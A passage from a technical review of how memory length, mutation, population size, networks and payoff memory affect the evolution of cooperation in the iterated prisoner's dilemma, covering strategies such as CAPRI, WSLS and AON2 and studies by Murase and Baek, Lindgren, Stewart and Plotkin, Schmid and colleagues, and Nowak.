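| 4 | Defects | Defects | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Defects | Defects | 0 | 0 |
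| 6 | Defects | Cooperates | 3 | −1 |
| 7 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 2 |

After round 3, the first four rules no longer apply, so Alice defects. She will cooperate again in round 7 at the earliest, and only if Bob defects in rounds 4 and 5 and cooperates in round 6. Each will then have earned a total of 4 over the first six rounds, compared with 12 if both had cooperated in every round.

If Alice remembered only two rounds, rounds 2 and 3 would look to her as if she had defected by mistake and Bob had punished her. She would cooperate in round 4, and Bob could repeat the trick, exploiting her twice for each time she exploited him.

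CAPRI is also much harsher than TFT-ATFT towards ALLC. After a slip, a CAPRI player cooperates and waits to be punished, but ALLC never punishes, so rule 5 applies. The player then defects until at least two more slips occur close together. When errors are rare, CAPRI therefore exploits ALLC almost all the time.

### CAPRI in evolving populations

Murase and Baek first simulated a population in which mutants used one of 121 reactive strategies. Rivals were more common when the population was small, the benefit of cooperation was low or errors were frequent, and partners were more common otherwise. They then added CAPRI, introducing it with a probability of 1%. It became far more common than the other strategies at nearly every population size, benefit and error rate they tried. The main exceptions were populations of two and an error rate of 1 in 100,000. At that error rate, partners were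 more common as a group, but CAPRI was still the most common single strategy. It also did better than TFT-ATFT when both were available.

CAPRI is less dominant when ALLC-like strategies can drift in. Murase and Baek (2021), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, tested a modified CAPRI against the 16 pure memory-1 strategies. As the benefit or the population size grew, it lost ground to other cooperative strategies. The modified CAPRI earns more than WSLS when they meet, but only ties with (1, 1, 1, 0), which defects only after mutual defection. So (1, 1, 1, 0) can replace the modified CAPRI by drift, and WSLS can then invade. Consistent with the robustness proof, none of a billion random memory-3 mutants had a better than neutral chance of replacing the modified CAPRI. However, the proof does not rule out neutral replacement.

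The same paper extends CAPRI to public-goods games with n players, where the strategy uses 2n − 1 rounds of memory. Any friendly rival in such a game needs at least n rounds of memory, because a player must work out whether one opponent is punishing another or attacking.

### Populations divided into groups

In these simulations, the researchers added the friendly rival themselves. In *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2023) instead drew mutants from all pure strategies with up to three rounds of memory. They first chose at random how many of each player's moves a mutant would remember, because otherwise almost every mutant would have used all three rounds.

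In a population where everyone plays everyone, only about one in a thousand residents was a friendly rival, which is more than chance would produce but too few to matter. Cooperation was still low at b/c = 1.5, even though both friendly rivals and AON3 can sustain it there. At b/c = 6 in a population of eight, cooperation was about 80% with three rounds of memory, compared with nearly 100% with one. Memory-1 strategies that exploit WSLS cooperate little with each other, but some memory-3 strategies can exploit WSLS and still cooperate with each other.

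This seems to contradict the memory-2 simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, in which cooperation rose sharply once b/c exceeded 1.5. But their players could randomize and had an error rate of one in a thousand, while Murase and Baek's players could not randomize and had an error rate of one in a million. The benefit of extra memory may therefore depend on which mutants appear and how often players make errors.

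Dividing the population into 1,000 groups of two changed the result. The model extends *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, which covered memory-1 strategies. Players interact only within their group but occasionally imitate outsiders. Within a pair, the strategy with the higher payoff tends to replace the other, which favours rivals. Because outsiders copy players with high payoffs, imitation between groups favours strategies that cooperate with their own kind.

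With one round of memory, no strategy can both cooperate fully and never be outscored, so WSLS and ALLD coexist. An ALLD player may copy a successful WSLS player from another group, but then loses to the ALLD player in its own group. A friendly rival can avoid being outscored by ALLD, take over the group and spread to others. With three rounds of memory, cooperation was close to 100%, even at b/c = 1.5. Results were similar with two rounds, as expected, since friendly rivals already exist at that memory length.

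Friendly rivals were most common when mutations made up more than about 0.1% of mutations and imitations of outsiders combined. Murase and Baek found that this threshold rose to about 1% with 100 groups instead of 1,000. Frequent mutation helps because it keeps introducing defectors, which remove the more lenient cooperators that would otherwise replace friendly rivals by drift. If mutation is too frequent, though, imitation between groups hardly matters and the advantage of grouping disappears.

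### Would random mutation find them?

A friendly rival can invade ALLD fairly easily once it appears. It earns almost the same as ALLD when the two meet, and b − c against another friendly rival. With 100 players, b = 3, c = 1, β = 1 and negligible errors, the formula for φ gives it about a one in ten chance of replacing ALLD.

Friendly rivals are harder to find by random mutation. About one in 8,000 random pure memory-2 strategies is a friendly rival, so one should take over from ALLD about once in every 80,000 mutants. For memory-3 strategies, this would take about 26 million mutants, more than the 10 million in a standard simulation. If mutants can have any cooperation probabilities between 0 and 1, a random draw will never produce a friendly rival, because some of a friendly rival's probabilities must be exactly 0 or 1. Murase and Baek suspect that strategies close to friendly rivals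 would still do well in divided populations, but they have not tested this.

Rarity can't fully explain why friendly rivals do poorly in undivided populations. The pure memory-2 strategies that Zhang and colleagues simulated in 2025 must have included the eight friendly rivals, yet cooperation stayed low until the researchers added CORE. CORE is not a rival, because ALLD outscores it. A strategy can therefore do better in an undivided population by resisting replacement than by making sure no opponent outscores it.

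Nowak noted in 2026 that nobody yet knows to what extent longer memory can help cooperation evolve when b/c is low. The answer may depend on how mutants arise. Murase and Baek drew each mutant independently of the residents, so a memory-3 strategy could appear among ALLD players in a single step. They suggest testing smaller mutations, which might make it easier or harder for friendly rivals to arise.

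## Does selection lengthen memory itself?

Murase and Baek's suggestion of smaller mutations has a precedent in Kristian Lindgren's 1991 paper, *Evolutionary Phenomena in Simple Dynamics*. Lindgren started with players who remembered a single move and let mutations lengthen or shorten their memory. His simulations test whether a population with short memory would acquire a longer one, which is a different question from whether long memory helps cooperation once players have it.

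### Strategies that can double in length

Lindgren's 1,000 players used Axelrod's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) in an endless game with a 1% error rate. Arthur writes in *Simple Dynamics with Rich Implications* that all strategies play each other in every generation, and that successful ones replicate and unsuccessful ones die out while the number of players stays fixed.

Lindgren counted memory in moves, not rounds. Memory 1 covers the other player's last move, memory 2 adds the player's own last move, and memory 4 covers both players' moves in the last two rounds. A strategy is a string of digits that give its next move after each possible history, with 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. TFT, for example, is 01, because it defects after a defection and cooperates after a cooperation. The population started with equal numbers of ALLD, ALLC, TFT and anti-tit-for-tat, the four strategies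 with memory 1.

A mutation could change one digit, cut the string in half, or duplicate it. Duplicating TFT gives 0101, which copies the other player's last move regardless of the player's own. The new strategy remembers more but plays as before, so selection does not act on the duplication. A later change to one digit can make the strategy's moves depend on the extra memory.

Runs differed, but a typical one began with a long period in which TFT and anti-tit-for-tat coexisted. Each earns an average of 2.25 a round against either strategy. ALLC can invade this mixture if TFT makes up more than about 75% of it, because TFT cooperates with cooperators. ALLD can invade if TFT's share is below about 69%, because anti-tit-for-tat cooperates with defectors. Between these levels, neither can invade.

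WSLS, which needs memory 2, came next. It also earns 2.25 against TFT and anti-tit-for-tat, but two WSLS players earn 2.95 from each other, so WSLS gains an advantage once it has a few players. Eventually strategies with memory 4 took over. The successful ones shared seven of their 16 responses, and all seven match AON2, the all-or-none strategy that defects for two rounds after a mismatch.

The payoffs at a 1% error rate show why AON2 can replace WSLS in this game.

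| Strategy | Payoff among WSLS players | Payoff among AON2 players |
|---|---|---|
| WSLS | 2.951 | 1.351 |
| AON2 | 2.974 | 2.913 |
| ALLD | 2.985 | 2.325 |

An AON2 mutant earns slightly more than WSLS residents, mainly by exploiting them after errors, and WSLS can't return once AON2 is common. ALLD can also invade WSLS, but it can't invade AON2. Selection would not favour the longer memory under all payoffs, though. When errors are rare, AON2 earns (R + P + T)/3 a round against WSLS, which is more than R only if T + P is greater than 2R. This is also the condition for ALLD to invade WSLS. With Axelrod's payoffs, T + P equals 2R, and errors give AON2 the advantage. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, AON2 would not be able to invade WSLS.

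Duplication also makes AON2 much easier to find. A random memory-2 mutant in the standard simulation almost never comes close to it. But two duplications turn the four digits of WSLS into 16, and changing two of these produces all seven shared responses. Both changes affect the response to mutual defection right after a mismatch. With only one of the changes, two players with the same strategy cooperate poorly, because after a slip they get stuck in a pattern where one exploits the other every second round.

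*Generic Behavior in the Lindgren Non-Spatial Model of Iterated Two Player Games* (1998) later found the same pattern of long stable periods and sudden turnovers across a wide range of parameters, but not when adaptation was switched off. In *Evolutionary dynamics in game-theoretic models*, Lindgren also describes a version of the model with finite-state machines, in which a very robust error-correcting strategy evolved.

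Hauert and Schuster (1997), in *Effects of increasing the number of players and memory size*, studied strategies that cooperate with some probability after a given history. They found that WSLS-like behaviour remained very successful with longer memories and with more than two players. Extra memory seems to have extended the WSLS rule without replacing it.

The evidence is weaker in *The world of strategies with memory* (2019), which started with all strategies up to a given memory length and had each pair play 100 rounds. Strategies of complexity 1 disappeared at the third stage of selection and those of complexity 0 at the seventh, leaving only the most complex. But the most complex strategies also vastly outnumbered the others at the start. And the simplest strategies outlasted the intermediate ones, so a little memory was not always better than none.

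### The volume of robust strategies

Lindgren's simulations show that memory can lengthen, but not whether this generally benefits cooperation. Stewart and Plotkin examined this question using what they call volumes, the fractions of random cooperative and defecting strategies that are robust. A cooperator here sustains full cooperation with its own kind, and a defector sustains full defection. Under strong selection, a mutant that starts at a disadvantage almost never takes over, so a resident strategy is robust if no single mutant can earn more than the residents.

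For memory-1 strategies in a large population, a short calculation gives the volumes. Let the resident play (1, p₂, p₃, p₄), with its responses to CC, CD, DC and DD in that order. The equation behind zero-determinant strategies becomes

v₂(1 − p₂) = v₃p₃ + v₄p₄,

where v₂, v₃ and v₄ are the shares of CD, DC and DD. A mutant's payoff minus the residents' b − c is v₂c − v₃b − v₄(b − c). Substituting for v₂ shows that no mutant earns more than the residents if

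p₃ ≤ (b/c)(1 − p₂) and p₄ ≤ (b/c − 1)(1 − p₂).

For win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), these conditions require b ≥ 2c, and for generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) they limit the probability of forgiving a defection to at most 1 − c/b. Both conditions are easier to meet when p₂, the probability of cooperating after being exploited, is low, so a cooperator that punishes exploitation has more freedom in its other responses.

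Stewart and Plotkin's simulations used a public-goods game in which contributing costs 1 and produces a total benefit of 1.2. With two players, this is a donation game with b = 0.6 and c = 0.4. If every free probability is equally likely to take any value, 21% of memory-1 cooperators and 30% of memory-1 defectors are robust. In a population of ten, the figures are 16% and 33%, because a mutant is one of each resident's nine opponents and gains by lowering the residents' payoffs. With one round of memory, defection should therefore be more common than cooperation.

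### Why memory helps cooperators more than defectors

Longer memories make the direct calculation much harder, since there are many more responses to consider. Stewart and Plotkin simplify it by describing a strategy through its effect on payoffs instead of its separate probabilities. In a two-player game, a cooperator forces the relation

φ(S₁ − R) = χ(S₀ − R) − Λ.

S₀ is the cooperator's own payoff, S₁ is the opponent's, and R is the payoff for full cooperation. φ measures how strongly the player punishes its opponent for earning more, and χ measures how strongly it rewards its own payoff with further cooperation. Λ is the average contingent punishment, which is extra defection in response to particular histories. If Λ is zero after every history, the strategy is zero-determinant. If Λ is large enough, the opponent must earn less than R.

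Memory length does not appear in this relation, but it affects how well a player can punish. If an opponent defects only occasionally, the last round will rarely show a defection. A player who remembers several rounds can respond to those rare defections, and each response takes away some of the opponent's benefit from cooperation.

A population of defectors can use memory to punish rare cooperators, but this achieves little because the defectors would have defected anyway. Stewart and Plotkin found that as memory grows, randomly drawn cooperators punish more effectively on average and randomly drawn defectors less effectively. The ratio of robust cooperators to robust defectors therefore rises with memory, just as the ratio of partners to defectors does among reactive strategies.

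They checked the calculated volumes by drawing a million random cooperators and a million random defectors and testing them against 100,000 random mutants with the same memory length. Each game lasted 2,000 rounds. The results agreed with the calculations, but the test was narrower than the theory, which covers mutants with any memory length.

Larger groups have the opposite effect. A player who stops contributing saves C but loses its share of the benefit from that contribution, B/n. With C = 1 and B = 1.2, defecting gains 0.4 a round in a group of two and 0.88 in a group of ten. Contingent punishment also matters less as the group approaches the size of the whole population, because it hurts other residents nearly as much as the mutant. If everyone plays in a single game, the only robust cooperators resemble TFT, and these cooperate unreliably when players make errors. In *Small games and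 long memories promote cooperation*, the preprint of the same study, Stewart and Plotkin add that every defecting strategy is robust when the whole population plays in one game.

### Letting memory and strategy evolve together

Stewart and Plotkin tested whether memory would lengthen by simulating populations of ten players who all began with one round of memory. Once the strategies had reached an equilibrium, mutations could also add or remove a round of memory, but never below one round. Memory carried no fitness penalty in these runs.

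In two-player games, memory grew quickly. Defectors were more common at first, as expected from the volumes, but cooperators overtook them as memory lengthened. The population's average payoff rose five- to tenfold. Since full cooperation yields a payoff of only 0.2 a round in this game, players must have been cooperating less than about a fifth of the time at the start.

When all ten players took part in a single game, memory reached only two rounds in 50,000 generations, and defection remained more common. The same mutations lengthened memory much more in two-player games, which suggests that selection caused most of the growth there. Random changes alone could explain some of it, because memory started at its minimum and could only lengthen at first.

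It is less obvious why selection should favour longer memory. A robust resident resists mutants with any memory, and by Press and Dyson's theorem, some memory-1 strategy always does as well as any longer-memory strategy against a fixed memory-1 resident. Stewart and Plotkin's explanation is that robust residents do not last, because neutral drift can replace them with another strategy of the same type, cooperative or defecting, that may not be robust. Mutants with longer memories are better on average at invading non-robust residents because they can punish more effectively.

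The theorem doesn't contradict this, because it concerns the best available strategy, not the average one. Some memory-1 mutant could exploit the resident just as well, but it may take many mutations to appear. Longer memory spreads because a random long-memory mutant is more likely to succeed, even though long-memory strategies are no more robust than the best short-memory ones.

### When memory has a cost

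The theorem matters more if longer memory lowers a strategy's payoff. A memory-1 strategy that would otherwise earn as much against the residents as a longer-memory strategy then comes out ahead. Stewart and Plotkin point out that someone could always design a memory-1 strategy that outcompetes a longer-memory one in this way. In their simulations of two-player games, however, memory still grew to an intermediate length despite the penalty. Long-memory mutants remained better at invading, which partly offset it. According to the preprint, cooperation also increased, but less than it did without the penalty.

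A small payoff penalty for longer memory could stop it from spreading where it is rare but be too small to eliminate it where it is already common. In Lindgren's game, an AON2 mutant earns only 0.022 a round more than WSLS residents, so even a small penalty for remembering the second round would keep it out. The same penalty would hardly matter in a population of AON2 players, who earn more than twice as much as a WSLS mutant.

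### When strategies change faster than memory

Schmid and colleagues reached a result less favourable to memory. They assume that players learn new strategies quickly but that their memory capacity changes slowly, as a biological trait might. A player's capacity determines whether it can use unconditional, reactive or memory-1 strategies.

Two players with fixed capacities first adapt to each other over a billion learning steps. At each step, one of them considers a random new strategy from its own class and is more likely to adopt it if it would earn more against the other's current strategy. Each capacity's average payoff against the other over all these steps then becomes its payoff in a larger game, in which the more successful capacities spread through the population.

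With b = 1, c = 0.2 and a selection strength of 100, a memory-1 player is at a slight disadvantage against a reactive player, earning 0.377 a round to the reactive player's 0.402. But two memory-1 players earn 0.478 each when they play each other, compared with 0.382 for two reactive players. Full cooperation would earn each player 0.8, so memory-1 pairs cooperate about 60% of the time and reactive pairs about 48%.

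The next table gives the payoffs at five costs. The last column, calculated from the other four, gives the share of the population that memory-1 players must exceed to earn more than reactive players, if nobody uses unconditional strategies.

| Cost c | Memory-1 against reactive | Reactive against memory-1 | Two memory-1 players | Two reactive players | Share needed for memory-1 to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
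| 0.1 | 0.559 | 0.566 | 0.664 | 0.538 | Any share |
| 0.2 | 0.377 | 0.402 | 0.478 | 0.382 | 6% |
| 0.3 | 0.248 | 0.288 | 0.322 | 0.267 | 36% |
| 0.4 | 0.156 | 0.205 | 0.210 | 0.180 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.142 | 0.135 | 0.114 | No share is enough |

At a cost of 0.2, losing the direct contest creates only a small barrier for memory-1 players, because they soon make up the loss when they meet each other. At 0.5, a reactive player earns more than a memory-1 player whichever type it meets, so reactive players take over. Everyone then earns 0.114, compared with 0.135 in a population of memory-1 players. Schmid and colleagues call this a memory dilemma because a smaller memory capacity displaces the one that gives a population the highest payoff.

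Weaker selection makes the dilemma more common. At selection strengths of 10 or below, memory-1 players never won in the long run, whatever the cost of cooperation. Reactive players, unconditional players or a mixture of the two replaced them. At a strength of 1,000, memory-1 players could persist when the cost of cooperation was low. Schmid and colleagues also compared one round of memory with two and found similar dilemmas.

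### Why a smaller set of strategies can win

The model includes no penalty for memory itself. Schmid and colleagues trace the disadvantage to the number of probabilities a player has to get right. When cooperation is hard to sustain, a player needs to find a strategy that nearly always defects. The chance that a random strategy has every cooperation probability below 0.1 is one in 10 for an unconditional player, one in 100 for a reactive player and one in 10,000 for a memory-1 player. Most random memory-1 strategies cooperate at intermediate rates, which leaves the player open to exploitation while it learns.

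They tested this explanation by giving all three types four random numbers. A memory-1 player used all four, a reactive player averaged them in pairs, and an unconditional player used the average of all four. Averaging makes extreme strategies rarer, so players with less memory no longer found them easily. The dilemma disappeared, and memory-1 players outperformed the others at every cost. When players with less memory instead used the most extreme numbers, the dilemma returned.

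Two other changes to the learning process had smaller effects. Letting players search until they found a better strategy strengthened the dilemma, because memory-1 players tended to find only slight improvements. Letting players sometimes imitate their opponents weakened it.

### What separates the two results

The payoffs can't explain why memory grew in Stewart and Plotkin's simulations but often shrank in Schmid and colleagues'. Stewart and Plotkin's two-player game has a c/b of 2/3, which is well within the range where reactive players replace memory-1 players in Schmid and colleagues' model at a selection strength of 100.

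Schmid and colleagues point to the difference in time scales. In Stewart and Plotkin's simulations, memory mutates alongside strategy, so a longer memory spreads whenever it comes with a strategy that can invade the current residents. Unsuccessful mutants die out quickly without hurting other players with the same memory. In the slower process, a memory capacity has to succeed on average across all the strategies its users try, including bad ones. A capacity that occasionally produces an excellent invader can therefore do well in the first model and badly in the second.

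Whether selection lengthens memory also depends on how players learn. In Stewart and Plotkin's model, players copy others in a population, so a new strategy must also do well against copies of itself before it can take over. In Schmid and colleagues' model, players mostly adjust to a single opponent, and success against one's own kind matters only later, when memory capacities compete. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) likewise attributes the benefit of longer memory to interactions across the population rather than to head-to-head contests, and finds it mainly when games are likely to continue.

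The studies also compare different memory lengths, with one round being the minimum for Stewart and Plotkin but the maximum in most of Schmid and colleagues' comparisons. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement, since the dilemma also appeared between one and two rounds. Neither study varied how fast memory evolves relative to strategy, so it is unclear how slowly memory has to evolve before a larger capacity becomes a disadvantage.

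## How do population size, mutation and networks change what memory does?

In the standard simulation, with 100 players and one mutant strategy at a time, players seem to need a long memory to cooperate when cooperation is costly. But Tkadlec and colleagues, as well as Nowak, found that players with one round of memory can also cooperate at high costs if new strategies appear often. Nowak's most striking results also depended on a large population.

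### Frequent mutation

In the main simulations by Tkadlec and colleagues, 100 or 200 players use reactive strategies. In each generation, every player adopts a random strategy with probability u, the mutation rate, and otherwise considers copying someone else. At u = 1, nobody copies anyone, and players cooperate half the time. As u falls, cooperation first drops towards zero, then jumps to nearly 100% at around u = 0.1. It peaks near u = 0.01 and declines as mutants become rare. Memory-1 players cooperate most at slightly higher mutation rates, between 0.03 and 0.05.

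To explain this pattern, Tkadlec and colleagues reduced the strategies to ALLD, ALLC and a GTFT that forgives one defection in ten, with b = 1 and c = 0.7. In an even mixture of the three, ALLD earns 0.37 a round, GTFT earns 0.18 and ALLC loses 0.03, so weak selection favours defectors, which accounts for the first drop in cooperation. If ALLC is rare, GTFT needs about 26% of the population to earn more than ALLD, and frequent mutation helps it reach that share by constantly adding GTFT players. At mutation rates between about 0.025 and 0.06, most players use GTFT and the cooperation rate is about 90%. At rates below about 0.004, nearly everyone defects nearly all the time.

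Mutation also slows the drift towards ALLC that lets ALLD invade indirectly. Against a defector, a GTFT player loses 0.07 a round and an ALLC player loses 0.7, so even a few defectors give GTFT an advantage over ALLC. Mutation keeps supplying defectors and so protects GTFT, as it protected friendly rivals in populations divided into groups. When Tkadlec and colleagues replaced ALLC with a second copy of ALLD, cooperation stayed high even when mutants were very rare, so ALLC is the reason cooperation collapses at low mutation rates.

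In *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) found that changing the mutation rate, the replacement rate or the length of memory could switch evolving strategies between cooperation and defection.

### Larger populations

Nowak simulated populations of up to 100,000 players. To make this feasible, he had each player choose one random partner per generation instead of playing everyone, so each player had two games on average. He also favored mutants near the edges of the strategy space. Each of a mutant's cooperation probabilities had a one-third chance of being 0.0001, a one-third chance of being 0.9999, and a one-third chance of being a random value in between.

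Drawing mutants' probabilities with a bias towards 0 and 1 makes good long-memory strategies much easier to find. About one memory-2 mutant in nine million has all sixteen probabilities within 0.1 of AON2, compared with one in 10¹⁶ under uniform draws. Without this bias, populations failed to reach the maximum payoff in many games.

Nowak set R = 1 and P = 0 and varied S and T, which covers the prisoner's dilemma and three milder games. In a single round, the best move is the opposite of the other player's in the snowdrift game, the same as the other player's in the stag hunt, and always to cooperate in the harmony game. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 0.01, memory-1 strategies reached the maximum payoff in every prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and harmony game he tested, and memory-2 strategies did so in all four types of game. With 100 players, payoffs stayed low in many prisoner's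 dilemmas. In a donation game with c at about 95% of b, the median cooperation rate among memory-2 players was 54% with 100 players, 97% with 1,000 and 99% with 10,000.

The population needs to be large because chance has less effect in large populations. Take the three-strategy example again, and suppose mutation keeps 1% of a GTFT population defecting. GTFT then earns only 0.0063 a round more than ALLC, and defectors start to spread once ALLC reaches about 22%. With the usual imitation rule and β = 10, the descendants of a single ALLC mutant reach that share about once in 50 cases among 100 players, but only about once in 20 million among 1,000, because ALLC has to gain ten times as many players against the same slight disadvantage. The larger population also produces ten times as many mutants, but this offsets very little of the difference.

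Nowak measured a similar difference for memory-1 players at c/b = 0.95. With 1,000 players, raising the mutation rate to about 0.0003 made periods of cooperation about 2.5 times as long, up to 50,000 generations. With 100 players, more mutation only shortened them. At all population sizes, periods of defection fell from around 100,000 generations to a few hundred, so in small populations mutation helped cooperation mainly by ending defection sooner. Tkadlec and colleagues had found that mutation also protects GTFT among 100 players, but their example used only three strategies and a lower cost.

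If mutants are rare, a larger population has the opposite effect. Tkadlec and colleagues prove that their three-strategy population then spends practically all its time at ALLD as it grows. GTFT has to pass its 26% barrier starting from a single player, and in a large population that is almost impossible. (Population size is also different from group size: Stewart and Plotkin found that cooperation becomes harder when more players take part in the same game, whereas all of Nowak's games have two players.)

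Under Nowak's conditions, a short memory can support cooperation even when the cost of cooperating (c) is nearly as large as the benefit (b). With 1,000 players and fairly strong selection, memory-1 players cooperated about 93% of the time at c/b = 0.99. To be stable at that ratio, an all-or-none strategy would have to remember 99 rounds, while a GTFT player needs to remember only one, as long as it forgives at most one defection in a hundred. With suitable settings, cooperation remained high up to c/b = 0.997 and collapsed at 0.998.

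In Nowak's simulations, cooperation failed when selection was very weak, and also when it was so strong that players almost never copied anyone who earned less. Most runs used a minimum error rate of one in 10,000. At about 1%, the rate in many earlier studies, populations earned less in some games, especially prisoner's dilemmas. Nowak also tested games that could end, but they lasted 1,000 rounds on average. His results therefore show that one round of memory can be enough in long games with few mistakes, but they are less informative about short games or those with more mistakes.

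### Why pure strategies still need a second round

Nowak does not explain why players limited to pure strategies fell short in every prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory but not with two, but earlier results suggest a reason. Of the three pure memory-1 strategies that cooperate fully with themselves when errors are rare, only WSLS retaliates against a player who exploits it. WSLS resists ALLD only if T + P < 2R. With Nowak's payoffs, that requires T < 2, but T was at least 2 in every prisoner's dilemma he tested.

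No pure memory-1 strategy could therefore resist defectors in any of these games. Among donation games, these are the ones where the cost is at least half the benefit. The result does not apply at lower costs, where WSLS is stable.

AON2 can't fully explain the success of pure memory-2 strategies, because it is stable only up to T = 3 and Nowak's games went up to T = 9. Friendly rivals are a more likely explanation. Eight of the 65,536 pure memory-2 strategies are friendly rivals, and they are equilibria in any prisoner's dilemma where full cooperation gives a pair the highest total payoff. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 0.01, ten mutants appear in each generation, so a friendly rival turns up about once every 820 generations in Nowak's runs, which lasted a million generations.

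Having these strategies available is not enough, though. Tkadlec and colleagues also simulated 100 players using pure memory-2 strategies, and cooperation hardly evolved at high costs, whatever the mutation rate.

In snowdrift games, memory-1 players can end up with low payoffs even when they can randomize. With R = 1, P = 0, S = 2 and T = 4, a pair earns most when one player cooperates and the other defects, which gives each an average of 3 if they share the two roles equally. They can share them by swapping every round, or by keeping the same roles until a mistake gives them a chance to switch. Nowak found that random memory-1 populations tend towards keeping roles, because this does better against random opponents. Selection then favours a version close to (0, 1, 0, 0), in which pairs spend about half their time in mutual defection and earn 1.5. Strategies that swap roles would earn twice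 as much, but they can't invade. Memory-2 players avoid this problem because they can both swap roles and keep them in stable, efficient ways.

### Players on a network

In the models so far, any player could meet and copy any other. In *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, Ketian Sun, Qi Su and Long Wang put players on a network, where they play repeated donation games with their neighbours and imitate neighbours who do well. Their model assumes that mutants are rare and selection is weak. They say cooperation "emerges" when players cooperate more than half the time in the long run.

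Every network has a coefficient τ. If τ is above 1, it equals the benefit-to-cost ratio at which cooperation emerges in a game with a single round. In endless games without errors, the ratio needed becomes

(5τ + 1)/(τ + 5) for pure reactive-1 strategies, and

(529τ + 239)/(239τ + 529) for pure memory-1 strategies.

In a network where τ is 10, repetition therefore lowers the benefit needed for cooperation from 10 to 3.4 for reactive-1 players and to about 1.9 for memory-1 players. In a population of 100 where everyone meets everyone, τ is −99, and no benefit is large enough for cooperation in a single round. With repetition, the benefit needed is about 5.3 for reactive-1 players and 2.3 for memory-1 players. So the network helps reactive-1 players more than memory-1 players, who already need little benefit without it.

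Both formulas have the form (Lτ + 1)/(τ + L). For L above 1, a smaller L means that cooperation emerges more easily. A short calculation gives L = 5 for reactive-1 strategies. There are eight of these strategies, because each of the four rules can start with either move. The calculation compares how much each strategy cooperates with itself and how much more it cooperates than its opponents do, averaged over all eight strategies.

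| Strategy | Cooperation with itself | Own cooperation minus opponents' |
|---|---|---|
| ALLC, either opening | 1 | 1/2 |
| TFT, cooperates first | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-tit-for-tat, either opening | 1/2 | 0 on average |
| TFT, defects first | 0 | 0 |
| ALLD, either opening | 0 | −1/2 |

The covariance of the two columns divided by the variance of the first is ρ, which measures how much strategies that cooperate with their own kind give away to others. Under weak selection, L = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). Here the covariance is 1/8 and the variance is 3/16, so ρ is 2/3 and L is 5. In a one-round game, ρ is 1 because a player who cooperates with its own kind has to cooperate with everyone. TFT lowers ρ because it cooperates with itself without giving others more than it gets from them.

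Any positive error rate removes this advantage. Each version of TFT then cooperates half the time when it plays itself, which reduces the variance to 1/8 when errors are rare. So ρ returns to 1, L becomes infinite, and the threshold for pure reactive-1 players returns to τ, which is 10 in the example.

With longer memory, L falls further in endless games, but shorter memory does better when errors are frequent or games are short. Among pure strategies, frequent errors make memory-1 players, but not reactive-1 players, less likely to cooperate than they would be in a single round. Among probabilistic strategies, reactive-1 players also do better at high error rates. Short games have too few rounds for longer memory to be useful. For example, pure reactive-1 strategies do best when the continuation probability is about 0.9, which gives an average of ten rounds.

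These thresholds describe how whole classes of strategies affect cooperation under weak selection, when good and bad strategies are almost equally common, not how often players cooperate once selection has removed the bad ones. This difference helps explain why Sun and colleagues found that pure strategies generally support cooperation better than probabilistic ones, whereas Nowak's memory-1 players needed probabilities between 0 and 1. A random probabilistic strategy usually responds only weakly to the other player's moves, but strong selection can pick out the few that respond well.

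### Remembering payoffs

Players in these models need to remember payoffs as well as moves, because they use payoffs to decide whom to copy. In the standard simulation, even a player who remembers only one round of moves compares average payoffs from every game with every opponent. In *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe studied what happens if players compare only the payoffs from their last round.

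Suppose players compare only their payoffs from the last round, and a single ALLD mutant appears in a large GTFT population that forgives defection with probability q. The residents earn b − c from each other. In a long game, the mutant's last payoff is b with probability q, when its opponent cooperates, and 0 otherwise. Under strong selection, players copy whoever has the higher payoff, so the mutant is more likely to copy a resident than the reverse only if q is below 1/2. If players compared average payoffs instead, the limit on q would be the usual 1 − c/b. When b = 10c, this would raise the limit from 1/2 to 9/10.

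The limit on q is higher for a player who remembers two payoffs, either from two rounds or from two opponents. If b is greater than 2c, a defector that received b only once averages b/2, which is less than b − c. Its average exceeds b − c only if it met cooperation both times, which has probability q². The limit is therefore q² < 1/2, or q below about 0.71. Averaging over all rounds with just one opponent restores the usual limit of 1 − c/b.

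In simulations with 100 reactive players and rare mutants, full payoff memory produced 52% cooperation at b/c = 3 and 98% at b/c = 10. Remembering only the last round reduced these figures to 37% and 51%, partly because defectors lasted longer. At b/c = 10, ALLD withstood an average of 798 mutants with last-round memory and 159 with full memory. Remembering two or more payoffs brought cooperation close to the full-memory level.

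These results also explain why Nowak's players could compare payoffs from only about two games each. Each payoff was an average over an endless game, which gives a player far more information about a strategy than one round does.

### Remembering who the opponent is

Players may also need to remember who they are dealing with. *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), by Alexandre Morozov of Rutgers University and Alexander Feigel of the Hebrew University, models players whose willingness to cooperate depends on the opponent. The players need to recognize opponents consistently when they meet again, but don't have to follow a rule of returning favours. Morozov says in Nautilus' *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (2026) that the model was an attempt to explain why, as Feigel had noticed, small populations of evolving neural networks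 always became cooperative.

The game Morozov describes is a donation game with b = 20 and c = 10, so two cooperators get 10 each, two defectors get 0, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 20 while the cooperator loses 10. If each player has the same probability of cooperating with every opponent, the population collapses into defection within about 500 generations, but cooperation can evolve if players can have a different probability for each group of opponents.

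Recognizing members of one's own group can replace remembering moves. If a share x of the population cooperates only with its own group and everyone else always defects, group members earn 10x on average and defectors earn nothing. The group therefore has an advantage as soon as it has two members, whereas TFT players lose the first round to each defector.

Cheaters take over among players who treat everyone the same and remember nothing, but not among players who reciprocate, although Morozov told Rutgers that the prisoner's dilemma had long implied that "cheaters always take over in the long run". In the new model, cooperation can also evolve among players who recognize their opponents but don't keep track of moves. Adami and Hintze's tagged players had used recognition in a similar way.

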